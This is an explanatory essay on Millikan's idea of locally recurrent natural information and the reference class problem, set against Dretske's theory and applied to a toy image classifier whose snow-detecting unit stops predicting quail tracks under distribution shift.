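# Millikan's Local Natural Information and the Training Distribution of Neural Networks

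## What is natural information, and what is a feature of a neural network?

Natural information is the information one state of affairs carries about another because the two are connected in the world. Smoke carries information about fire, and the rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, whether or not anyone looks. Philosophers have worked on the notion since the 1970s, mostly hoping to use it to explain perception, knowledge and thought. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that such information can be local: tracks of a certain shape can be a sign of quail in one forest but not in the next. An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, which engineers tune on a collection of examples. After tuning, the network also has internal states that correlate with things outside it. Asking whether the collection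 of examples can serve as the network's equivalent of Millikan's forest requires some vocabulary from both philosophy and machine learning.

### Signs and representations

A natural sign is a state of affairs from which an observer could learn about another, because the two are connected whether or not anyone observes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2007) points out that smoke can be informative about fire even if the connection between them is imperfect. Nor does anyone need to have designed the sign. Botanists learn from tree rings, though the tree itself makes no use of them.

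Beliefs, maps and weather reports differ from smoke because they have representational content. This content is what they present as being the case, and it can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the distinction between correct and incorrect representation as arguably central to the subject. The distinction doesn't apply to smoke. If smoke from a theatre's smoke machine drifts into the street and a passer-by calls the fire brigade, only the passer-by has made a mistake.

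Philosophers call information factive if something can carry it only when it is true. The American philosopher Fred Dretske built this requirement into the theory that set the terms of the debate, in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) wrote that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. He still wanted to explain beliefs in terms of information, even though beliefs can be false. He proposed that a structure in the brain acquires, through learning, the role of carrying a certain kind of information. Its content is the information it developed to carry, even when it fails to carry it.

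### Dretske's definition

For Dretske, a signal r carries the information that s is F when two conditions hold together:

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1.

The vertical bar means "given", and k stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of petrol given the reading is 1. The second condition excludes whatever the receiver could have been sure of without the signal.

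Stegmann's *Evolution and information* retells a guessing game of Dretske's that shows the role of k. A nut lies under one of four shells, and shells 1 and 2 have been turned over and found empty. When shell 3 also turns out to be empty, players who saw the first two turns learn that the nut is under shell 4, while a newcomer who missed them learns only that it is not under shell 3.

Dretske had reasons for refusing any probability below 1. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F (probability 0.91) and the information that s is G (also 0.91) without carrying the information that s is both, because the joint probability can be lower. If F and G are independent, it is about 0.83. Chains of signals have a similar problem. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may still leave A below 0.9, and then C does not carry the information that A, even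 though each link meets the threshold. A lower threshold would also separate information from knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, although the probability is 0.94. Theories that accept less than 1 face some of these problems. For instance, if C raises the probability of B and B raises the probability of A, C does not necessarily raise the probability of A.

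The probability must also rest on a lawful connection. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it hangs in but not about a neighbour's room at the same temperature, because its reading depends only on the first room. Likewise, if every sphere in some collection is plastic by accident, a brain state can carry the information that an object is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic. Dretske later relaxed the demand for a law. According to Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), by 1988 Dretske required only "some condition, lawful or otherwise" that explains why the correlation persists.

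A probability of exactly 1 still looks unattainable, because a voltmeter's spring could weaken, the resistance of its leads could change, or someone could tamper with it. Dretske replied that people always assess information within a framework of fixed and stable conditions, which he called channel conditions, and that within this framework they have probability 0 of failing. Similarly, people call a refrigerator empty although it is full of air. Given that the spring and leads work properly, the pointer carries information about the voltage. If every logical possibility counted, no signal would carry any information. Dretske conceded that what one treats as fixed is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic, and he thought that ordinary talk of knowledge is loose in the same way.

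Many critics found the requirement too strict even with this allowance. Scarantino calls this the Stringency Problem and illustrates it with a doorbell. Even if intact wiring counts as a channel condition, children who ring and run away are an ordinary occurrence, and they push the probability of a visitor, given the ring, below 1. Stegmann adds that a cold spell can give a tree an extra ring, and that a web can tremble when the spider has caught nothing. Botanists still use rings to date trees, and spiders still use trembling webs to find food. Patrick Suppes, an early critic, objected in *Probability and information* that people want instruments to give them an estimate of some physical quantity, and that such knowledge is partial and subject to error.

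The objection is strongest for animals. In *What has Natural Information to do with Intentional Representation?* (2001), Millikan held that most of what an animal needs to know about its surroundings is not available as information in Dretske's original sense. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, she argued in her 2004 book that if a sign had to make its object certain by a law of nature, no animal could ever learn from signs. Dretske could answer by including the children on the street, and whatever shakes the web, in the channel conditions. That keeps the probability at 1, but whether a sign carries information then depends on what one has agreed to ignore.

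A second complaint concerns representation. Artiga and Sebastián note in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that if a brain state can represent only what it carries information about in Dretske's sense, it can never misrepresent. They identify this and the near-impossibility of certainty in nature as the two deep problems that made informational theories lose support.

### Coincidence and probability-raising

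Anyone who bases natural information on imperfect correlations must decide which kind of correlation counts. Stegmann distinguishes two kinds in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*. The first is the degree of coincidence of A with B, which is the proportion of As that occur with a B, or P(B|A). The second is probability-raising, where A raises the probability of B if P(B|A) is greater than P(B|not-A).

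Let A be an alarm call and B a nearby predator, and suppose that a predator is nearby on 20% of the occasions when a bird calls. If predators are never nearby without a call, then P(B|A) = 0.2 and P(B|not-A) = 0, so a call raises the probability of a predator. Now suppose that predators are also nearby on 20% of the occasions when no bird calls. The degree of coincidence, P(B|A), is still 0.2, but P(B|not-A) is now 0.2 as well, so a listener who hears a call has no more reason to expect a predator than one who hears none.

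Rats are sensitive to the difference. In *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, Robert Rescorla (1968) taught 80 rats to press a bar for food, then removed the bar and exposed them to two-minute tones and brief electric shocks. ("CS" is the conditioned stimulus, here the tone.) He split the rats into ten groups, each with a set probability of shock per two-minute interval while the tone was on and a set probability while it was off. Afterwards he returned the bar, played the tone without shocks and measured how much the rats slowed their pressing, as an index of fear.

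The tone clearly suppressed pressing in the group with a shock probability of 0.2 during the tone and 0 otherwise, but had little or no effect in the group with 0.2 in both conditions. The total number of pairings did not explain the rats' fear either. Rats with a probability of 0.1 during the tone and 0 outside it received far fewer shocks together with the tone than rats with 0.4 in both conditions, but showed much more fear of the tone.

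Twenty years later, Rescorla's *Pavlovian Conditioning* (1988) reported that the basic results had been found repeatedly in other kinds of conditioning. The results count against the idea that animals need anything close to certainty, because rats learned to expect a shock from a tone even when four out of five tones neither preceded nor accompanied one. They do not refute Dretske's definition, which concerns what it takes to know something. Dretske could say that the rats came to expect a shock without having the information that one was coming.

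Probability-raising is not sufficient for learning either. Rats that have already learned that a light predicts a shock learn little about a tone later presented with the light, although the tone also raises the probability of shock. Stegmann also cites quail that learned to avoid coloured water that had preceded an illness but did not learn to avoid flavoured water. A sign can carry information that a particular animal or neural network does not learn to use.

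### A small image classifier

Imagine a ranger who photographs animal tracks in one forest and wants a program that sorts the pictures into quail and hare. Each picture is a grid of 64 by 64 grey dots, so to the program it is a list of 4,096 brightness values. The network has a layer of 50 units. Each unit multiplies every brightness value by a number of its own, called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not:

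activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆ + b).

The result is the unit's activation for that picture. A final unit combines the 50 activations into one number between 0 and 1, which the ranger reads as the probability that the track is a quail's.

The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are useless. The ranger supplies a training set of 10,000 photographs, each with the correct label. A training program compares the network's answers with the labels, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. No one specifies which regularities in the photographs the network should use, so any that help predict the labels can end up in the weights.

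Suppose that after training, unit 17 has a positive activation whenever the ground in the picture is snow, and an activation of zero otherwise. Unit 17 is then a feature: a measurable pattern in the network's activations that responds to some property of the input. A feature need not be a single unit. The 50 activations fix a point in a space of 50 dimensions, and a direction in that space corresponds to a weighted sum of activations. Such a sum can follow the snow even if no unit does so alone. (Many machine-learning papers call the snow itself a feature. For natural information the internal sense matters, because the issue is what an inner state carries about the outside world.)

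A researcher who does not know where to look can use a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. She labels 2,000 photographs "snow" or "no snow", records the 50 activations for each, and fits a simple formula that predicts the label from the activations. If the formula also works on photographs she held back, the activations correlate with snow, at least among pictures like hers. The probe does not show whether the final unit uses that correlation.

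Engineers usually treat the training set as a sample from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. It assigns a probability to every possible pair of photograph and label, including pairs that the ranger never collected. Nobody observes this distribution directly, and a finite set of pictures is compatible with many different distributions. Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data the network is later used on: P_train(x, y) ≠ P_later(x, y), where x is the photograph and y the correct label. No kind of shift changes the weights, so once training has stopped, the network computes the same activations for the same picture as before, and only the relation between those activations and the world changes.

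Rescorla's test sessions were a shift of this sort. The rats heard the tone as before but no longer received shocks. They continued to fear the tone for a while, but they were still learning, and most of the fear faded over the following days. A network with frozen weights can't adjust to a shift by learning in this way.

Now suppose the ranger photographed quail mainly in winter and hares mainly in summer. Snow appears in 4,500 of the 5,000 quail pictures and 500 of the 5,000 hare pictures. The next year, a colleague takes 5,000 more pictures of each animal, but in all seasons, and snow appears in half of each set. Unit 17 responds to snow exactly as before.

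| Photographs counted | P(quail), unit 17 active | P(quail), unit 17 inactive |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both years together | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Stegmann's distinction was made for calls and predators, but the same calculation applies to unit 17. In the first year's pictures, activity in the unit greatly raises the probability of quail. In the second year's pictures, it doesn't change that probability, as with the rats that had equal probabilities of shock. On Dretske's definition, the unit carries the information that there is snow, but in all three rows it lacks the information that there is a quail track. If the ranger had photographed quail only in winter and hares only in summer, the first row would be 1 and 0. The unit would then also meet Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1 for quail, if we counted the ranger's habits as a channel condition.

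Real tracks raise the same difficulty. Graham (2000), in *Transferring Knowledge*, observes that marks in the snow carry information about wildlife only relative to local circumstances. If fraternity members have been pressing fake quail tracks into the snow, even a genuine track carries at best the information that wildlife or pranksters are nearby. The track has the same shape as it would in a forest without pranksters, but it belongs to a different set of tracks.

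If a feature indicates something because of a correlation, one has to decide which cases to count the correlation over. Philosophers call the set of cases in which one counts a frequency its reference class. Rescorla could avoid the issue because he had fixed the relevant cases himself, as the sessions in his conditioning chambers. No experimenter has fixed them for a track or a unit in a network. For the track, one could count every track in the forest. For the unit, one could count the 10,000 photographs in the training set, everything that the training distribution makes possible, or whatever pictures the network goes on to receive. Millikan's idea was that the world itself determines the right reference class, which is the range over which a correlation holds for a reason.

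## What is locally recurrent natural information?

Locally recurrent natural information, or local information for short, is Millikan's term for information that rests on a correlation that holds for a reason within a limited range of cases. She calls that range the domain of the sign. She introduced the idea in an appendix to *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000) and developed it in chapters 3 and 4 of *Varieties of Meaning* (2004). In 2007 she wrote that those chapters had stated it confusingly, and readers still disagree about what some of her conditions require.

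### InformationL and informationC

The 2000 appendix, which also appeared as the essay *What has Natural Information to do with Intentional Representation?*, separates two kinds of natural information. InformationL requires a law of nature that connects the sign with what it signifies. InformationC requires only a correlation that persists for a reason, even if it is imperfect or holds in only one region. Millikan thought informationL too rare to meet most of an animal's needs, and she suspected that Dretske himself often relied on a less strict notion than he had defined.

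Kiritani (2008), in *Proper Names and Local Information*, illustrates the softer notion with fuel gauges. Their readings correlate with the amount of fuel in the tank, although some broken gauges read "full" when the tank isn't. Dretske could exclude the broken ones by making good working order a channel condition. But in Kiritani's view, Dretske never made clear what determines which gauges belong to the class over which the correlation holds. Millikan's answer was that repetition within a local domain determines it.

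Millikan had another objection to informationL. Suppose a fox has no way of telling quail from pheasants. Pheasants could produce any state in its brain that quail produce, so the state carries at most the informationL that a quail or a pheasant is near. If animals could represent only what they have informationL about, the fox could have no idea of quail as such, a consequence Millikan rejected. On the softer view, an animal can represent one kind of thing without being able to tell it from another, which seems right for a fox whose wood has never had pheasants. She did allow that one basic kind of perception depends on informationL.

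### A correlation that holds for a reason

Correlations hold between types, such as tracks of a certain shape and the presence of quail. An individual track (a token of the type) occurs once, so it can't correlate with anything, but it carries information as a member of its type. The definition from 2000 that Stegmann quotes also requires "a reason, grounded in natural necessity," why the correlation extends to later times or to other parts of a locale.

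Quail have feet of a certain shape, soft ground takes their impression, and the birds stay in the wood because it has food and cover. These facts might explain why tomorrow's tracks will mostly come from quail, as yesterday's did. Each fact depends on ordinary causal laws, but it isn't a law of nature that tracks of this shape come from quail.

Millikan wanted a reason for the correlation to continue because she was interested in learning. In *Varieties of Meaning* she described the natural sign as fundamentally an epistemic notion. On her account, to learn from a sign is to follow in thought a connection that exists in nature. An animal that has found a correlation in some cases will expect it to continue. If the expectation proves right, that is luck unless something carried the correlation over from the old cases to the new ones.

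Scarantino thinks the requirement is unnecessary. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which every coin in Goodman's pocket happens to be silver at some moment. If you already know this and then learn that a certain coin is in the pocket, you learn that the coin is silver, even though the correlation is accidental. Scarantino concludes that Millikan conflated what information is with when it is transmitted reliably. He grants that accidental correlations are unreliable, since nothing ensures that the next coin to enter the pocket will be silver. He also grants that a theory of representation may have to reintroduce the requirement.

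Animals don't follow the requirement either, since, as Stegmann points out, neither individual learning nor evolution is sensitive to whether anything sustains a correlation. For example, rats that fell ill after eating a food have learned to avoid it, even though exposure to x-rays caused the illness. On Millikan's account, these rats acquired a habit without learning anything about the food. That is reasonable, and it suggests that the requirement is justified in a theory of what animals can find out from signs but unnecessary in a theory of how they come to behave as they do.

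Millikan accepted several kinds of reason. B may cause A directly, as a quail's foot makes a track. The causal route may be indirect, as when cattle upstream break down the bank and the current carries the mud to someone who can't see them. Or two causally independent courses of events may run in parallel. In northern seas, for instance, magnetic north and oxygen-poor water lie in roughly the same direction, and some bacteria steer by magnetic north to reach the water. Raiskums (2005), in *Philosophy of Lang/Semantics*, a review of the 2004 book, accordingly reports that a locally recurrent sign needs no causal connection with what it signifies. Kiritani, in a note on the same chapter, reports that a causal connection is sufficient. The two reports are compatible because a causal connection can be sufficient without being necessary.

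*Tracking the Domains of Conventional Signs*, a later chapter of *Varieties of Meaning*, extends the notion to human language. It counts true sentences as locally recurrent natural signs, provided that they came about in the normal way. One speaker says "it's raining" because she sees the rain, another because he hears it on the roof, and a third because she has read the forecast. No single causal path leads from rain to the words, but among English speakers the words keep coinciding with rain, and not by accident. Millikan's main test for a locally recurrent sign is this kind of non-accidental coincidence over a domain. The sentences of liars and confused speakers fail the test because they did not come about in the normal way.

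### The domain

According to Shea's review *R.G. Millikan, Varieties of Meaning*, the domain of a natural sign is the region and period in which the reason for the correlation continues to hold.

A river separates two woods. Quail live in North Wood, with a few stray pheasants, and pheasants live in South Wood, with a few stray quail. Quail and pheasant tracks have the same shape. A naturalist examines 1,000 tracks in each wood and finds out which bird made each one.

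| Tracks counted | Made by quail | What the count suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in North Wood | 95% | The track is a sign of quail |
| 1,000 in South Wood | 5% | The track is a sign of pheasants |
| All 2,000 | 50% | The track is a sign of neither |

All three percentages are correct. A fox in North Wood that follows the tracks will usually find quail, so the pooled figure badly understates what it can learn there. The pooled figure also depends on how many tracks the naturalist examined in each wood. If she had examined 9,000 in North Wood and 1,000 in South Wood, it would have been 86%, even if the birds lived in the same places.

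Millikan's rule is to count cases over the whole area in which the same reason explains the correlation. The tracks in North Wood mostly come from quail because of the birds that live there, and that explanation holds only as far as the river. North Wood is therefore one domain and South Wood another. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* states that the same tracks are natural signs of quail in one domain and of pheasants in the neighbouring one. The rule also excludes artificial selections. Someone could draw an irregular line on the map around the 50 pheasant tracks in North Wood and report that quail made 0% of the tracks inside it, but nothing would keep the figure at 0% when new tracks appeared there.

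The fox doesn't need to know any of this. Shea remarks that an organism can keep to a domain well enough by happening to live mainly within it. If the fox swims the river, it will follow the same tracks and usually find pheasants. This is also a reason not to define the domain by the fox's inclinations. Shea considers counting whichever tokens the sign's user is inclined to act on, and observes that this raises awkward questions about what the user would do in circumstances it never meets. A fox from North Wood would act on the tracks in South Wood too, so its inclinations would put both woods into one class and return the figure to 50%.

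### How strong the correlation must be

Dretske's definition set the required strength of correlation at a probability of 1. Millikan gave no number, but in a 2004 passage that Stegmann quotes, she counts a correlation as strong enough if it has "actually influenced sign use," through either genetic selection or learning.

Millikan had good reason not to set a threshold, because the strength an animal needs depends on what is at stake. Shea mentions predators, which are so dangerous to ignore that even weak signs of them are worth acting on. Suppose that a predator is nearby on 5% of the occasions when a small bird hears a rustle, and on 0.05% of the occasions when it doesn't. The bird loses 1 unit of feeding if it flies off, and the equivalent of 1,000 units if it stays when a predator is there. After a rustle, the expected loss from staying is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so the bird should fly.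 Without a rustle, it is 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5, so the bird should keep feeding. Selection could easily favour birds that fly at a rustle, even though 19 of every 20 flights would be unnecessary.

Millikan's wording is in the past tense, so it requires that a correlation has influenced an animal, not just that it could. Stegmann argues that, taken literally, this condition makes local information a relation between the sign, what it signifies, and a user that has evolved or learned to exploit the connection. Millikan may not have intended this consequence. Before any fox had learned to follow the tracks in North Wood, there would have been a correlation in the wood but no information. One of the referees of Stegmann's paper preferred a milder reading, on which the correlation need only be strong enough to be usable. Stegmann thinks the literal reading fits better with Millikan's later writing,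 which treats natural information as existing only relative to an animal that can use it.

One advantage of the literal reading is that it makes information specific. A track in North Wood correlates with quail, but also with feathers, two-legged animals and seed eaters, and it would carry information about all of these if every correlation counted. On the literal reading, only correlations that have shaped the use of the sign count, so the track carries information for the fox about what the fox learned to find.

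Millikan also left open what kind of correlation she meant. She wrote about strength, which suggests the degree of coincidence (here, the share of tracks that quail made). But her examples, such as the dances of bees and the tail-splashing of beavers, fit probability-raising equally well. Stegmann suggests adding probability-raising as an explicit condition, since animals generally need it to learn and Millikan's notion is about learning. The rustle example supports his suggestion. A rustle coincides with a predator only 5% of the time, but it is useful because it makes a predator a hundred times more probable than silence does.

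Stegmann also suggests that Millikan's account can justify an animal's inferences because they mostly turn out true. This works for the fox in North Wood but not for the bird, whose inference from rustle to predator is usually false, even though the correlation between rustles and predators is strong enough to have shaped its behavior.

### Signs of individuals, and chains of signs

Laws of nature don't mention particular people, so a theory that bases information on laws has difficulty explaining how anything could be a sign of one person. A theory of local information can explain this. In Shea's example, a certain facial appearance correlates with your mother's presence. Because faces change slowly, the correlation will still hold in a year. The domain in which it holds is limited in time, because her face will eventually change, and also in space. If her identical twin moved in, the appearance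 would stop being a reliable sign of your mother in your house, even though no law of nature had changed.

Kiritani extends the idea to proper names. The philosopher Saul Kripke holds that people use a name for an object because they learned it from others who used it that way, in a chain that leads back to the object. Uses of the name therefore correlate with reference to the object within the community that shares the name, and Kiritani concludes that they carry the local information that a speaker is referring to that object.

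A sign can also be a sign of another sign. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* gives the example of a pattern on the retina that is a natural sign of a track in the ground, which is a natural sign of quail. Suppose that in daylight 95% of such patterns come from real tracks of the right shape (the rest come from fallen leaves), and that quail made 95% of the tracks in North Wood. If quail and pheasant tracks are equally easy to see, the pattern comes from a quail track in about 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%, of cases. The chain holds only where the reasons for both correlations hold, which is in North Wood in daylight.

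Millikan's account avoids the problem that chains pose for a fixed threshold below 1, because it sets no such threshold. Each added link can still weaken the correlation, and a long enough chain will leave it too weak to have influenced anyone.

Millikan held that natural signs also have a related feature, which Raiskums, summarising the fourth chapter, calls productivity. In linguistics, productivity means that speakers can form sentences no one has used before and still be understood. The fuel gauge shows how natural signs could be productive too. Its needle may stop where it has never stopped before, and the new position still corresponds to an amount of fuel, because the same mechanism relates every position to some amount.

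### Wild tokens

Pheasants made 50 of the 1,000 tracks in North Wood. Philosophers call tracks like these wild tokens, meaning occurrences of a sign type without the thing that usually accompanies it, in this case a quail. Does a pheasant's track in North Wood carry the information that a quail has passed?

Millikan's answer was no, because only tokens that connect with the signified thing in the usual way carry information about it, and in North Wood the usual way is for a quail to make the track. She still held this view in 2013, when, Scarantino reports, she discussed a boy whose fever is caused by flu. His fever is not a sign of measles, however closely fever and measles are correlated in the area. The rule keeps local information factive and preserves the usual distinction between information and representation, on which only representations can be false.

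Stegmann objects that the rule undermines the theory it belongs to. All 1,000 tracks are tokens of one type, and that type correlates with quail. If this correlation is why a track carries information, the 50 pheasant tracks should carry it too. If they don't, carrying information requires more than correlation. He adds that the fox can't tell the two sorts of track apart and treats them alike. He thinks it would be mysterious for the fox to respond in the same way to tracks that carried no information for it.

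Millikan has a partial reply. In the 2000 definition as Kiritani quotes it, the correlation exists *because* each instance of the sign "is connected with what it represents in a way that recurs." One could take this to mean that the correlation in the wood shows which connection recurs, and that this connection determines which tracks carry information. Millikan would then be conceding Stegmann's main point, since correlation alone would no longer suffice, but the resulting view is coherent. It is harder to apply to sentences about rain, because facts about rain lead to words in so many ways that "the usual way" has no obvious meaning beyond "not by lying or by mistake."

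We can explain the fox's behaviour without assuming that this particular track carries information. Stegmann himself argues that a correlation between types explains what an animal does on a particular occasion by explaining how it acquired the disposition to do it. The fox learned to follow tracks because most of them led to quail, and it follows this one because it has that disposition and the track has the right shape.

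Scarantino attacks the rule with an example about fever. In some population, a person has a probability of 0.1 of having dengue, 0.1 of having measles and 0.1 of having flu. Among people with a fever, the probabilities are:

- P(dengue | fever) = 0.0001
- P(measles | fever) = 0.99
- P(flu | fever) = 0.1001

The probabilities can add up to more than 1 because a person can have two diseases at once. Fever makes dengue a thousand times less probable and measles almost certain, but barely changes the probability of flu. On Scarantino's reading of Millikan's 2013 theory, a sign carries information about something if a non-accidental pattern relates the two and the thing is actually the case. Such a pattern relates fever to all three diseases, so if the patient has dengue, the fever is a sign of dengue even though it makes dengue much less probable. Requiring a positive correlation fixes this but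 leaves a problem with flu. If a patient has only flu, the fever is then a sign of flu, even though no one could have learned about the flu from it. It is not a sign of measles, which anyone would have inferred from the fever.

Millikan's 2004 conditions answer part of this objection. Fever raises the probability of flu only from 0.1 to 0.1001, which is too small a rise for any doctor to have noticed, so the correlation has never influenced how people read a fever and doesn't count. Doctors could well notice that fever makes dengue far less probable, but they would then learn to read fever as a sign that the patient does not have dengue. So of the three diseases, fever in this population can be a sign only of measles. The remaining problem is the roughly 1% of feverish patients who don't have measles. Their fevers carry no information about measles, although they give a doctor exactly the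 same grounds for suspecting it as the fevers of the other 99% do.

In Scarantino's second case, a laboratory rat hears a bell that almost always precedes a shock, but once in a thousand trials precedes sugar pellets instead. He argues that on one of those rare trials Millikan must call the bell a sign of pellets, even though the rat freezes as it would for a shock. This case is weaker than the one about fever, because the rat's earlier trials explain the freezing, just as the fox's past explains why it follows a pheasant.

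Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini had proposed a different treatment in *Information without Truth* (2010). They held that when a doorbell raises the probability of a visitor, it carries the information that there is *probably* a visitor, which can be true even when nobody is there. They didn't apply the idea to wild tokens, but Stegmann shows how it would work. A pheasant's track in North Wood carries the same information as a quail's track there, that a quail has probably passed. This is true even though a pheasant made the track, so nothing false has to count as information.

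The word "probably" can mislead, because a signal can make something more probable and still leave it unlikely. Scarantino imagines a signal that raises the probability of something from 0.01 to 0.02. Saying that this signal carries the information *that* the thing is so would suggest far more support than it gives. The proposal also makes the choice of reference class matter more. A track makes it 95% probable that a quail has passed if we count over North Wood, and 50% probable if we pool the naturalist's two samples. On Millikan's view, this choice helps to determine whether the track is a sign of quail at all. Under the proposal, it also affects what the track carries information about, because the probability is part of the information.

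The ranger's image classifier has wild tokens as well. In the first year, 5,000 pictures contained snow, and 500 of those showed hares. Suppose that the ranger's habit of photographing quail in winter counts as a reason for the correlation between snow and quail. By Millikan's rule, the activity of unit 17, which responds to snow, can carry the information that there is a quail track in at most 4,500 of the 5,000 cases. By Scarantino and Piccinini's rule, in all 5,000 cases it carries the information that a quail track is probable, to degree 0.9. A hare picture and a quail picture can produce exactly the same activation, so a researcher would have to look at the tracks themselves to discover which of the unit's activations carried Millikan's kind of information.

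One could also accept that natural information can be false. Shea, whose account of correlational information drew on Millikan's, wrote in 2007 that even tokens without the usual accompaniment belong to the type that carries the information. If tokens inherit what their type carries, the pheasant's track carries the false information that a quail has passed. According to Stegmann, Kraemer argued in *Against "Soft" Statistical Information* that this is a serious fault in Shea's account, because nearly everyone in the debate, including Millikan, assumes that natural information can't be false. Common assent is a weak argument by itself, but Stegmann gives a better one. If smoke could carry false information about fire, the capacity for falsehood would no longer distinguish beliefs and maps from smoke, and philosophers would need to find some other difference.

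Baker (2021), in *Natural Information, Factivity and Nomicity*, defends the older view that natural information is both factive and based on laws. Baker argues that philosophers who gave up factivity confused two separate problems. Dretske's theory was too strict because it required laws, not because it required truth. In North Wood, for example, none of the 1,000 tracks would be a sign of quail if that required a universal law, but 950 would be if it required only a true connection, even though the other 50 are pheasant tracks. Millikan can therefore at least consistently combine factive information with merely local correlations, although Baker keeps the laws and accepts that information of this sort can't by itself determine the content of an animal's states.

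Baker also disagrees with Millikan about the reference class, and holds that no theory of natural information can remove that ambiguity on its own. If Baker is right, the reason behind a correlation cannot determine, as Millikan intended, that the fox's tracks belong with the others in North Wood and not with those across the river, without appeal to anyone's interests.

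## What fixes the boundaries of a domain?

In 2004, Millikan held that a domain extends as far as the reason for the correlation does. Three years later she defended local information against a rival definition by Nicholas Shea. Over the following decade she moved towards a view on which the domain also depends on the animal using the sign. The same track can fall into different classes under the two views, for example when a fox hunts on both sides of the river.

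### One track, several classes

A naturalist finds a track beside a pond in North Wood. Suppose that quail made 95% of the tracks in North Wood, but only 60% of the tracks beside ponds in the two woods together. The track belongs to both classes, and neither class contains the other. The probability that a quail made it is 95% relative to the first class and 60% relative to the second. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Roth and Tolbert (2025) define it in much the same terms in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*.

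The naturalist could count only the tracks beside ponds in North Wood. But this track is also small, fresh and in mud, and each further detail leaves fewer tracks to count. Roth and Tolbert describe a life insurer that wants to know how likely a customer called Alice is to die within a year. If the insurer looks for past customers who resembled Alice in every way, it finds none. It can relax this requirement in many ways, which produce groups of customers with different death rates. Roth and Tolbert write that training a machine-learning model amounts to finding such groups automatically and does not avoid the problem.

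They are more hopeful about large numbers of predictions. If two models disagree about many cases, the disputed cases form a class of their own, and the outcomes in that class will show that at least one model is wrong. This could settle a dispute about ponds, but not whether tracks from South Wood should count at all, because the method starts from a given distribution that supplies all the cases. Millikan's domains are an attempt to answer the prior question of which cases should count.

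Gilbert Harman raised a version of this difficulty early in the debate about information, in a commentary on Dretske's 1983 précis, according to Mann's *Consequences of a Functional Account of Information* (2018). An event has a probability only as a member of some class of events, and usually nothing singles out one class. If so, Dretske's definition assigns no definite probability to what a particular signal is about, and so no definite information to the signal.

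### Shea's definition and the magnetic bacteria

Shea wanted to state Millikan's notion more exactly. In his 2007 definition, which Stegmann quotes, a sign R carries the correlational information that condition C obtains if and only if, "for a common natural reason within some spatio-temporal domain D",

chance(C | R occurs) > chance(C | R does not occur).

This combines probability-raising with Millikan's demand for a reason. It drops her condition that the correlation must have influenced how some animal uses the sign, so R carries information about every condition whose chance it raises in this way. Shea meant "chance" to be objective and more than a frequency but, as Scarantino notes, he postponed a full explanation.

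Millikan replied that simple representational systems use local information, not Shea's substitute for it. Scarantino quotes her complaint that Shea's description "does not capture anything definite". Shea had not specified how to choose the domain D, and the result depends on that choice.

Her main example was the bacteria that steer by the Earth's magnetic field. They contain tiny magnetic structures that line them up with the field like compass needles. In the northern hemisphere the field lines slope downwards to the north, so a bacterium that swims north along them goes deeper, where the water contains less oxygen. In the southern hemisphere the lines slope upwards to the north, so swimming north would take it towards the surface. Southern bacteria swim south along the lines and so also reach the bottom.

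A bacterium's compass points toward oxygen-poor water if the domain D is the northern hemisphere, and away from it if D is the southern hemisphere. If D is the whole ocean, the two relations roughly cancel out. Millikan added that one could draw a Star of David on the sea with a particular bacterium at its centre and measure the correlation inside it. Every bacterium lies within infinitely many such areas.

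Shea's definition excludes some of these stars. If a star straddles the equator, the field lines slope down to the north in one part and up in the other. No common reason holds throughout such a star, even if most of it lies in the north and the compass points to oxygen-poor water more often than not. But a star that lies wholly in northern waters passes the test, because the same reason holds inside it as outside. The compass might be right 99% of the time in a calm gulf and 80% of the time on a coast where currents mix the water. Both areas qualify as D, as does any area that contains them and stays in the north. Millikan's objection therefore succeeds against the idea that a sign has one definite strength, but it is weaker against the idea that a sign in a given place indicates one thing and not its opposite.

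Millikan's 2004 rule was to count over the whole area in which the same reason holds, which rules out the small stars. However, one can describe a reason more or less specifically. "The lines slope down and oxygen decreases with depth" covers the gulf and the coast, while "the lines slope down, oxygen decreases with depth and the water is still" covers only the gulf. Unless something favours one description, the rule does not determine which area to count over.

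### Information for an animal

Millikan (2012), in *Natural Signs*, proposed to solve the problem by treating natural information as an affordance for the animal or species that would interpret it. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. Grass is food for a cow but not for a fox, although its chemistry is the same for both. Similarly, on Millikan's proposal, a track can be a sign for one animal and not for another.

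A year later, in her chapter *Natural information, intentional signs and animal communication* (2013), she specified which cases count for a given user. The right reference class, as Scarantino quotes her, is "the very samples sampled by the animal or species" that uses the sign. For a northern bacterium, these are the times when it and its ancestors used their compasses to swim. A star-shaped area drawn on a map is irrelevant unless the bacteria happen to have lived in exactly that area.

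In the same chapter, Millikan replaced correlation with a broader notion, the non-accidental repetition of a pattern, because some signs occur only once. The fizzing of a particular bomb is a sign that it will explode, and Suzy's mitten on the path to the side door is a sign that she is home from school, even if neither event belongs to a series. Millikan treated a continuing correlation as a very small pattern that recurs many times. A large, detailed pattern might recur only once, but the more detail it has, the less likely the repetition is to be an accident. Suppose you have heard a song once and now hear ten notes that match its opening. If each note were a random choice among eight, the probability of a match would be about one in a billion, so you can expect the rest of the song to follow.

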